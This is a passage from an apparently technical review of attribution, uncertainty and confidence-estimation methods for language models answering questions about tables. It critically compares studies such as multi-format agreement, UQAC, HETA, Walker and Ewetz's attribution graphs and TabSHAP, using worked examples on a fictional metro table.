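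Suppose Corwin also opened in 2015, creating a tie in the metro table, and the model gives "8" and "65" a probability of 0.5 each. If the baseline is the original table, where "8" has a probability of 0.99, entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.693. Corwin's year is the only cell that differs, so it receives the whole increase of 0.637. But the model could be just as certain with a baseline in which Belmont opened in 2016, and then Belmont's year would receive the increase instead. The scores explain why the model is less certain relative to the chosen baseline table.

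Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, also warn that uncertainty gradients tend to vanish. Their method for image classifiers, UA-Backprop, divides up the entropy instead of taking its gradient. It splits each class's part of the entropy, −pᵢ log pᵢ, among the raw scores and then among the pixels, in shares that add up to one. With two classes at p = 0.5, each contributes 0.35, so the map is not blank. The attributions are all positive by design, so the method could not mark a table cell that makes a model more certain. Their total would be correct even if the entropy were assigned to the wrong pixels.

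Disagreement between models can also signal uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) computes ordinary attribution scores for each model in a group, then takes the variance of each feature's scores. If one model gives a cell a score of 2 and another gives it −2, the average is 0 but the variance is 4. On tasks that predict a number, the resulting scores were substantially more faithful than those of standard methods applied to the uncertainty. For a large language model, the computation needed to run several versions would be a serious obstacle.

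Uncertainty scores are also hard to evaluate. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested the variance approach on wine-quality data and handwritten digits using eight measures, which agreed little with one another. Gradient methods did better than perturbation methods on consistency and on whether extra uncertainty in the model showed up in the scores. But Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that the variance approach is not valid for explanation methods that rely on random sampling, so the comparison put some perturbation methods at a disadvantage.

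Shapley values do not use gradients. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) use them to divide entropy among the features. In one of their examples, a feature X sets the average outcome and another feature, Z, sets how widely outcomes spread around it. Ordinary Shapley values give X all the credit for the prediction. Entropy-based values also give credit to Z, which matters when judging how far to trust the prediction.

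*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) covers answers with several parts. Their uncertainty can be scored for the whole answer, for each part separately, or for each part given the earlier ones. Suppose a model gives equal probability to "Belmont, 8" and "Corwin, 65". The city and the number each have an entropy of 0.69, but the city determines the number, so the whole answer also has an entropy of 0.69, not 1.39. Scoring each part separately would count the same uncertainty twice. Scoring each part given the earlier ones would assign all of it to the city, and Koenen and colleagues prove that these scores add up to those for the whole answer.

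*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) applies the Shapley approach to language models. Its method, ShaQ, identifies ambiguous phrases in a question. For "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", one language model marks two ambiguous phrases and another writes two possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question under all four combinations, and a fourth groups answers with the same meaning. The Shapley value of a phrase is its share of the entropy that the clarifications remove. ShaQ needs neither gradients nor token probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

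Lee and colleagues tested whether the total score separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones. With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, a set of questions that may have several answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for the best existing method. With GPT-5.4-mini on AmbiEnt, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.59. A version that clarified one phrase only after all the others did no better than guessing on AmbiEnt, much as occlusion misses duplicate cells.

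ShaQ could probably detect that the word "revenue" is unclear in a question about a table, but it would not detect a number that the model misread, because clarifying the question would not remove that error. None of these studies had a language model answer questions about tables, so nobody knows how well uncertainty scores would identify the right cells.

### Asking the model and comparing its answers

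The best evidence on detecting wrong table answers involves no attribution. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, compared five ways to measure a model's confidence. Two of them ask the model directly:

- For stated confidence, the model gives a percentage along with its answer.
- For P(True), the model answers first and then judges in a separate turn whether its answer is correct.

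The other three compare repeated answers:

- Self-consistency asks the same question five times with some randomness. Confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one.
- Semantic entropy groups equivalent answers among the same five and converts the entropy of the groups into a confidence score.
- Multi-Format Agreement, which Voss introduced, asks the question once each with the table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV (plain text with commas between cells). Confidence is again the share of answers that match the most common one.

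If the metro table yields "8" in three formats and "65" in the fourth, the answer is 8 with a confidence of 0.75.

Voss measures calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, here ten of them. For N answers, with n_b of them in bin b, it is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

GPT-4o's stated confidence was above 95% for nearly every answer, so almost all its answers fall into one confidence bin. Its calibration error is therefore about 0.23, the difference between its average confidence (99.5%) and its accuracy (76.2%).

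These are the results on WikiTableQuestions. In the last two columns, the first figure is for stated confidence and the second for agreement between formats:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.23 → 0.11 | 0.52 → 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.29 → 0.12 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.30 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
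| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.30 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.24 → 0.09 | 0.81 → 0.78 |

All five models were overconfident by 23 to 30 points. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its stated confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement between formats distinguished them much better, with an AUROC of 0.78, though this figure comes from 500 questions instead of the 2,000 used for the other models.

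Voss's main calibration measure, a smoothed version without bins, gives larger errors of 0.35 to 0.64, which are hard to reconcile with the other figures. For GPT-4o, the smoothed error is 0.35, although nearly all its answers had almost the same confidence and the gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.23. The binned figures are safer to use.

Accuracy exceeded 85% when all four formats produced the same answer and fell below 40% when fewer than three did. A user could accept unanimous answers and check the rest, but this requires running every question four times. Using three formats kept most of the benefit. For Llama, AUROC was 0.74 with four formats, 0.72 with three and 0.67 with two.

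### Why agreement helps

On WikiTableQuestions, asking Llama the same question five times in one format worked about as well as varying the format, with an AUROC of 0.75. Answers to hard questions may therefore be unstable whatever causes the variation. Voss suggests that a model whose answer changes with the format is relying on surface patterns instead of the table's structure, but the results don't require this explanation.

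Combining agreement between formats with the two sampling methods raised Llama's AUROC to 0.82, from 0.74 with the best single method on the same questions. Voss concludes that changing the input and resampling the output reveal different kinds of failure. But the combination uses nine answers per question, while each single method uses only four or five. A comparison with nine answers in one format would show how much of the gain comes from the formats.

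Agreement can't reveal an error that occurs in every format. If a model recalls an outdated figure from training, or always confuses "opponent" with "opponents", it may give the same wrong answer four times. Voss notes that the models had almost certainly seen WikiTableQuestions in training, so some of the agreement may come from memory.

The same calculation can be done by shuffling the rows several times instead of changing the format, and measuring how often the answers agree. Questions that depend on row order, such as "Who is listed first?", would have to be left out. Reordering rows and columns can change accuracy more than changing the format usually does, so it would probably produce more disagreement. No one has tested whether this would separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

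### A harder benchmark and an exception

Voss repeated the comparison on 836 questions from TableBench, which covers numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis. No model answered more than 43% of them correctly with any method. The table shows AUROC:

| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Format agreement | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
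| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.85 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.77 | – | – | – |

Again, comparing answers worked better than asking the model how confident it was, for every model where Voss tried both. The gap was smaller than on WikiTableQuestions, mainly because stated confidence was more informative. For GPT-4o-mini, format agreement beat stated confidence by only 0.03, which could be chance.

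Voss describes format agreement as matching the sampling methods with 20% fewer answers, four instead of five. On TableBench, it did worse than they did for all three models that allow the comparison. For Llama, the fifth answer seems well worth generating, because sampling also improved accuracy. The most common of five samples was correct for 42.5% of TableBench questions, compared with 34.3% for the most common answer across formats. On WikiTableQuestions, the figures were 80.4% and 69.6%. Part of this difference may come from the prompt, because only the format test also asked for a confidence score.

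Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception to the general pattern. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 on WikiTableQuestions, better than format agreement at 0.78. It used more of the scale than the other models, and its confidence differed more between right and wrong answers. Voss suggests Gemini's training may be the reason but does not test this. However, Gemini's P(True) was no better than guessing on WikiTableQuestions and worse than guessing on TableBench, where the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers.

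### Table size and question complexity

Voss also tried to correct the model's stated confidence afterward with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts confidence into an estimated chance of being right. For Llama on WikiTableQuestions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03 but left AUROC at 0.52. Lowering every score along the same curve corrects overconfidence without changing which answers rank highest.

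Adding information about the table and question raised AUROC to 0.62:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence only | 0.52 |
| With the number of rows and columns | 0.59 |
| With the types of data in the columns | 0.52 |
| With the complexity of the question | 0.60 |
| With all of these | 0.62 |

A question's complexity here means how many words it has and whether it contains words that call for an operation, such as a sum. Llama was less likely to be right when the question was complex or the table had many rows. Its stated confidence was almost uninformative, so nearly all the improvement must come from recognising hard questions, and someone could make much the same estimate before the model answered.

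Voss dates the five models to the second half of 2024 or slightly earlier, although Gemini 2.5 Flash is from 2025. They are several generations behind current models. Lee and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but on ambiguous text, not tables. The small 2025 models that cited table cells in VITAB-A were still overconfident, but their confidence concerned the citations. The results therefore support the method of comparing repeated answers more strongly than they support any particular figure for a current model.

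Voss's five methods did not include token log-probabilities. The poor results for stated confidence don't show that a model's internal probabilities would do equally poorly, because a model that writes "99%" may still have given its answer a probability of 0.6. Voss cites work on generating database queries in which rescaled probabilities did better than asking the model to check itself. The same comparison would be easy to add for direct table answers from open models such as Llama.

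### Using attention to choose which probabilities count

Token probabilities are harder to use when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose it writes "Belmont is the newest metro, so the answer is 8", with probabilities of 0.6 for "Belmont" and 0.99 for "8" (invented figures). The probability of "8" is high because it doesn't reflect the earlier doubt about "Belmont". Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens would include that doubt, but also any uncertainty about wording that doesn't affect the answer. In an example from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a model wrote the word "At" with a probability of only 0.252, although its reasoning was probably not uncertain at that point.

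Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, use attention to decide which tokens to count. Their method, UQAC, works backwards from the answer:

1. It finds up to three earlier tokens that received the most attention when the model wrote the answer. It uses the 16 attention heads with the lowest entropy, ignores the first token of the prompt, which often acts as an attention sink, and reduces the weight of the most recent tokens.
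2. It repeats this for the tokens it has found until it reaches the prompt.
3. It keeps at most ten of these tokens, choosing those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's.
4. It adds up the probability of the answer together with these tokens, and with variants that replace one token by a plausible alternative.

If S is the set containing the chosen tokens and their variants, the confidence is

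P(answer | prompt) ≈ Σₛ∈S P(answer, s | prompt)

In the metro example, UQAC would ideally select "Belmont" and ignore "so the", giving a confidence of about 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59. A variant with "Corwin" would add almost nothing to that, because the model would be unlikely to continue with "8".

Li and colleagues tested UQAC on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and on the mixed reasoning tasks of BBH. The table shows AUROC followed by calibration error, averaged over nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

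| Confidence score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.45 |
| Stated confidence | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.40 |
| Self-consistency | 0.66 / 0.29 | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| UQAC | 0.61 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.26 | 0.67 / 0.24 |

UQAC had a much lower calibration error than the answer's own probability, but it ranked answers no better on two of the three sets and slightly worse on MATH. The probability of the whole response ranked mathematics answers well partly because wrong answers tended to be longer, and greater length lowers this probability.

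The calibration results are less impressive than they look because Li and colleagues selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On such a set, a method that always reported 50% would have a calibration error of zero. The answer's own probability is usually close to 1, so multiplying it by the probabilities of other tokens can improve calibration by bringing it closer to 50%, even if those tokens have little to do with the error.

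Removing attention from UQAC, so that it picks tokens only by their similarity to the answer, is a better test of how much attention contributes. This lowered AUROC by only 1 to 2 points on three small models, so attention adds some information about which tokens matter, but not much.

UQAC has not been tried on tables. It uses attention to select tokens only from the model's reasoning, never from the table. If a model answers "8" directly, UQAC has no tokens to select and gives the same result as the ordinary probability of "8". If the model reasons first, UQAC could include the point where it chose a row or copied a figure, but would still miss a wrong figure that the model copied with high confidence. Running UQAC, plain log-probabilities and repeated sampling on the same WikiTableQuestions answers would show whether attention helps to detect errors that the other two methods miss.

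## Whether attribution scores reflect what the model computed

Attribution scores can identify the cells a model used even if they don't help predict its errors. To test whether they identify those cells, researchers change parts of the input in order of score and check whether the output responds as expected.

### Deletion and retention tests on a table

A deletion test of a heatmap for the metro question, whose answer is 8, has four steps:

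1. Rank the table's cells by attribution score.
2. Record the probability of "8" with the complete table.
3. Delete the highest-ranked cell, run the model again and record the new probability of "8".
4. Continue down the ranking, then average the drops in probability.

If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall sooner than when the cells go in random order. These figures are invented:

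| Cells deleted | Heatmap's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The average drop, known as comprehensiveness, is 0.77 in the heatmap's order and 0.27 in random order. A retention test keeps only the highest-ranked cells, and the drop, known as sufficiency, should then be small.

Removing a cell with its separator shifts the rest of its row, so some of the drop in probability in a deletion test may come from damage to the table. The probability of "8" could then fall to 0.45 even if none of the three deleted cells mattered. Deleting cells in the heatmap's order causes the same damage, and the test can't separate its effect from that of losing evidence.

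Retention tests damage the table even more. If only "newest", "2015" and "8" remain, the model has no headers or rows. It may still answer 8 because 8 is the only number left that could be a station count.

Researchers can avoid most of this damage by changing only the cell contents, not the separators or headers. Replacing Belmont's 2015 with 1980 makes Corwin the newest metro, so a model that compares the years should change its answer from 8 to 65. That change is better evidence of the comparison than a lower probability for "8", which could have many causes.

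### Keeping the amount of text equal

Deletion tests can also favour some methods over others for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this problem in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two tests meant to be gentler than outright deletion. Soft-NS scales each token's score to between 0 and 1 and keeps the token's embedding with that probability, otherwise setting it to zero. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so it tends to remove the high-scoring tokens.

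Let Δ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and Δ₀ the same distance when every embedding is zero. Then

retention (Soft-NS) = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

removal (Soft-NC) = Δ / Δ₀

Higher is better for both. But a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so it can do well on retention whatever its ranking. These are the uncorrected results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb, a set of film reviews that the model labels positive or negative:

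| Method | Words kept | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Input x Gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Saliency uses the gradient alone, and DeepLIFT compares the model's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. Value Zeroing is a perturbation method that sets a token's internal representation to zero. Random scores came second because they kept ten times as many words as Value Zeroing did.

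The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Without the correction, the first method would keep 1.11 tokens on average and the second 1.7. With α = 0.5, the first method's scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which also add up to 1.7. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

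On the film reviews, the correction nearly reversed the retention ranking. Attention and Value Zeroing moved from the bottom to the top two places, and random scores fell to last. The order was similar for a second model, Mistral-7B.

The corrected tests still don't give one stable ranking. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B over five datasets, which cover film reviews, yes-or-no questions, stories and biographies:

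| Method | Type | Retention | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Saliency | gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Input x Gradient | gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | gradient and attention | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value Zeroing | perturbation | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | gradient | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | – | 0.510 | 0.377 |

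In the removal test, random scores did better than Integrated Gradients, Input x Gradient and DeepLIFT. Either these three methods are poor at finding the words that matter, or the test mostly measures damage to the text, which removing random words causes just as well. The results for the smaller models don't settle which explanation is right. On one dataset, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words.

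Grad-ELLM came first on removal for all three models, but Huang and Chan gave it an advantage by choosing its number of layers separately for each model and dataset, based on its results on these same tests. They ran most rival methods with default settings, and Integrated Gradients with 16 points along the path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. For one of the two smaller models, Grad-ELLM's lead also depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, without which Value Zeroing and attention would come first.

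An ordinary deletion test ranked the methods differently again. Value Zeroing did best for Llama-3.1-8B, and attention did best for Mistral. Value Zeroing took about 45 seconds per review, while attention took 0.3 seconds.

Equalising the amount of text still leaves the table damaged. Huang and Chan acknowledge that inputs with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text. In a table, the zeroed tokens would include separators and parts of numbers. None of their datasets contains tables, so the ranking could change again for table questions.

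### HETA's results

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports a much clearer winner, its own method. HETA's score for a token combines three quantities:

score = M × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × I)

M is the token's share of the attention that flows through the layers to the answer. S measures curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. It can reveal influence where saturation makes the slope zero. I is the change in the model's output probabilities when the token is masked.

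The comparison covers GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium 14B and Llama-3.1-70B on three text datasets. HETA came first in every case. On LongRA, which tests whether a model can link related words across a distracting sentence, these were some of the removal scores:

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | −1.48 |

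ReAGent is a perturbation method that replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a smaller language model. Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers.

The size of HETA's lead is doubtful for several reasons. The study uses Soft-NC and Soft-NS without controlling how much text each method keeps. One of HETA's three components masks tokens and measures the effect on the output, which is close to what the tests do. The scores also don't fit the formulas above, under which removal can't be negative and retention can't exceed 1. HETA's retention score on LongRA is 2.31 for GPT-J, so the study must use some other scale. Attention rollout has the same removal score, −1.48, on all three datasets with Llama, which suggests an error.

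Another test uses 2,000 prompts that each join an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer. The score is the share of attribution on the passage minus the share on the story. The shares add up to one, so the score can't exceed 1, but HETA's scores range from 4.25 to 5.10. The passage also always comes second, close to the question, so a method that favours the end of the prompt would score well without finding any evidence. Even with correct numbers, the test would measure plausibility, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled the relevant words.

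### Probabilistic attribution

The probabilistic score of Shilpika and colleagues avoids unnatural inputs because it weights each possible replacement for a token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. A language model doesn't provide these weights directly, because it predicts each token only from the text before it. Bayes's rule gives each weight as the probability of the replacement given the earlier text, times the probability of the later text given the replacement, divided by the sum of these products over all replacements.

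Suppose a model gives the answer "8" a probability of 0.9 with the real metro table, which lists 8 stations for Belmont, and 0.01 if the table lists any other number. Given only the rest of the prompt, the model would assign a probability of 0.1 to the cell containing 8. The answer's average probability over the possible station counts is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, and the cell's score is ln(0.9 / 0.099) = 2.2.

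A separator in the same table would score almost zero, because the surrounding text makes a separator there nearly certain. The model may still need it to find the right column. A token can therefore score low because it is predictable, even if the model uses it.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with five other methods, including Input x Gradient, occlusion and ReAGent, on six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Across four tests, including deletion and retention, their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases. They used only seven prompts, so the results are weak evidence for any ranking of the methods.

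They also tested one of their scores by changing the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B had given a confused answer to a question about a passage on the Cassini space probe. Part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, and "Sentence" seemed to suit the model better in that position. When they made that substitution, the model correctly answered that the launch was in 1997. A user learns more from this result than from a small advantage on a deletion test.

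The amount of computation is a problem for tables because the method tries every vocabulary token at every position. A table of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 would require about 128 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most likely replacements, which would take much less computation.

### Do the rankings agree?

In all three studies, the authors' own method did best on at least one main test, but the results for the other methods differ. ReAGent is often the strongest rival in the HETA study. In Huang and Chan's study, it beat only random scores on retention for both smaller models, though they had limited its search to save time. Attention rollout came last on removal for Llama-3.1-70B in the HETA study, while last-layer attention came second on removal for the instruction-trained version of that model in Huang and Chan's. Differences in the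 methods' settings may explain some of these results, but a reader can't assume that the winner of any one study is the best method for tables.

Agreement between attribution methods also does not establish that their scores reflect what the model computed. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored features inside a language model, then switched the features off or strengthened them to measure their effects. The attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but poorly with the measured effects. Two heatmaps that highlight the same table cell may therefore both be wrong.

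*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims a generally better method should state which failure it fixes and what it gives up. For HETA, this would mean stating that it fixes saturation but needs more computation and memory, which is more useful than reporting that it ranks first in a table of scores.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better tests cannot remove every limit on attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing at some common questions about a model, such as whether raising an input would raise the output or whether changing the input slightly would have any effect.

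The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

An example with one input shows the problem. Let the real input be 1 and the baseline 0, and take three models:

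| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| f(x) = 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| f(x) = 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |

Completeness requires the score to be 1 in all three cases, so the score can't distinguish the models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with each behaviour, and both have the same score.

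They state the result in terms of a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two behaviours. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising one behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising the other, each taken for the least favourable model. For every rule the user might follow,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these scores can guarantee more.

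The theorem has four conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its real value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any of the relevant ways near the input and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The user knows nothing else about the model that would narrow down the possibilities.

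The first condition matters for tables because a cell can only change from one piece of text to another, while embeddings are continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues write that their results would extend to inputs with enough separate values, though they don't prove it. The same difficulty arises with cells, since Integrated Gradients follows a line from the baseline to "2015", which may give no information about how the model would treat "1990".

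Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the example, the slopes at 1 are 1, −1 and 0, which correctly identify the three models. But gradients are reliable only for very small changes, and replacing a year in a table is not a small change to its embedding.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets and asked both questions about them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data. These networks received each row as a short list of numbers, while a language model reads a whole table, so the results don't show how often the scores mislead for language models.

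An analyst can avoid this problem by deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% ever changes the output by more than 1%, and assume that the output can't change faster than the input. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, trying five random values of one feature detects such an effect at least 92% of the time and never gives a false alarm. For ten features that may change together, they estimate that this takes about 20,000 runs.

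Questions about tables can be much easier to test. To find out whether a model looks for the latest year, one can change Corwin's year to 2020 and see whether the model answers 65. Attribution can still help choose which cells to change first, much as Mudrakarta and colleagues used it to choose their attack phrases.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry much the same information, such as a country's gold medals and its total medals, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging over several models makes the scores more stable but gives up completeness within a group of related features.

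### Answers reached through written reasoning

A model may take its final answer from its own written reasoning. If it writes "Belmont is the newest metro. It has 8 stations. The answer is 8," the last "8" can come from the second sentence. Wang and colleagues studied attention by layer and found that in the middle and late layers, final-answer tokens drew on the reasoning text rather than the table. A heatmap for the final token may therefore highlight almost nothing in the table, even if the table determined the answer.

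In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on a model's short answers to 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. These scores correctly explain how the model predicted its next word, but they don't show how much the question shaped the whole answer. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt didn't matter.

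Nguyen proposes that researchers state five things with every set of scores: the quantity they explain, what they hold fixed, which part of the output they explain, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive a score. For the metro answer, if researchers excluded the model's earlier sentences from scoring but left them in the input, all the scores would go to the prompt. They would still explain only the last step, because the sentence "It has 8 stations" would stay the same even if the table changed.

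Nguyen also found a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models. The choice of sub-networks can change along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, and the scores then no longer add up as they should. Keeping the original choice reduced the error substantially.

#### Passing credit back through the steps

Walker and Ewetz trace this indirect influence with an attribution graph. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that each step's direct scores for the prompt and earlier steps add up to one. They then pass credit for the answer back along every path to the prompt.

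Suppose the direct scores for the three sentences about Belmont are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | Years | Station count | Question | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Belmont is the newest metro. | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 2. It has 8 stations. | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | – |
| 3. The answer is 8. | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Judged by its direct scores alone, the final sentence doesn't depend on the years at all. But the years can affect it through the earlier sentences in three ways:

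- through sentence 1 only: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- through sentence 2 only: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07
- through sentence 1, then sentence 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224

The total for the years is 0.374. The same calculation gives 0.45 for the station count and 0.176 for the question, so the three add up to one. If A is the matrix of direct scores and I is the identity matrix, the formula for all the totals is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

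where A² covers paths with two links, A³ paths with three, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested the graph with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using deletion tests on whole sentences. It improved results by an average of 11% on two sets of retrieval tasks and 16% on mathematics problems. The graph did better than direct scores in all 80 comparisons, which is strong evidence that direct scores leave something out.

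The 40% average improvement in the paper's summary comes from a different measure, which counts how many of the relevant sentences in a mathematics problem receive a roughly equal share of the credit. This measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a model doesn't have to rely on every relevant sentence equally.

The graph's scores must add up to one, so all of the credit always goes to the prompt. If a model wrote "Belmont is the newest metro" from memory, the graph would still divide the credit for that sentence among the years and the question. Removing the years would show whether the model needed them.

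The graph also can't prove that the written steps led to the answer. One could test this by changing the first sentence to "Arden is the newest metro" and letting the model continue. If it then answers 42, Arden's station count, the answer depends on that sentence. If it still answers 8, the model may have found the answer directly in the table.

### Language models that classify table rows

Faithfulness is easier to test when the input is a single row and the output is one of a few labels. Chaudhary and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two such tasks. The model used 14 facts about a person to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and 13 medical measurements to predict heart disease.

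Each row is a list of labelled fields, such as "age:50 workclass:private". After removing complete fields, TabSHAP measures how close the model's predictions stay to the original ones:

v(S) = 1 − JSD(P, Pₛ) / ln 2

P is the model's distribution over the labels given all the fields, and Pₛ is its distribution given only the fields in S. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much they differ. It is 0 if they are the same and ln 2 if no label has nonzero probability in both. If removing some fields lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, v is 0.91.

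To calculate these distributions, TabSHAP adds up the probabilities of different spellings of the same label, such as "Yes" and "yes". Otherwise, an answer's probability would be split among its wordings, a problem that would be harder to solve for free-text answers.

When Chaudhary and colleagues deleted fields in TabSHAP's order, the model's confidence fell faster than when they deleted them in random order or in an order based on XGBoost, a conventional prediction program trained on the same kind of data. But the XGBoost order explains a different model, so it is a weak baseline. The study does not compare TabSHAP with gradients, attention or simple occlusion. TabSHAP also removes fields in exactly the way the deletion test does, which should help it do well on that test.

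The scores don't show whether a field made "yes" more or less likely, because v falls in both cases. To find out whether someone's occupation counted for or against them, a bank would have to look at the probabilities. TabSHAP also subtracts the lowest score from every score, so the lowest-scoring field always gets zero, even if the model uses it.

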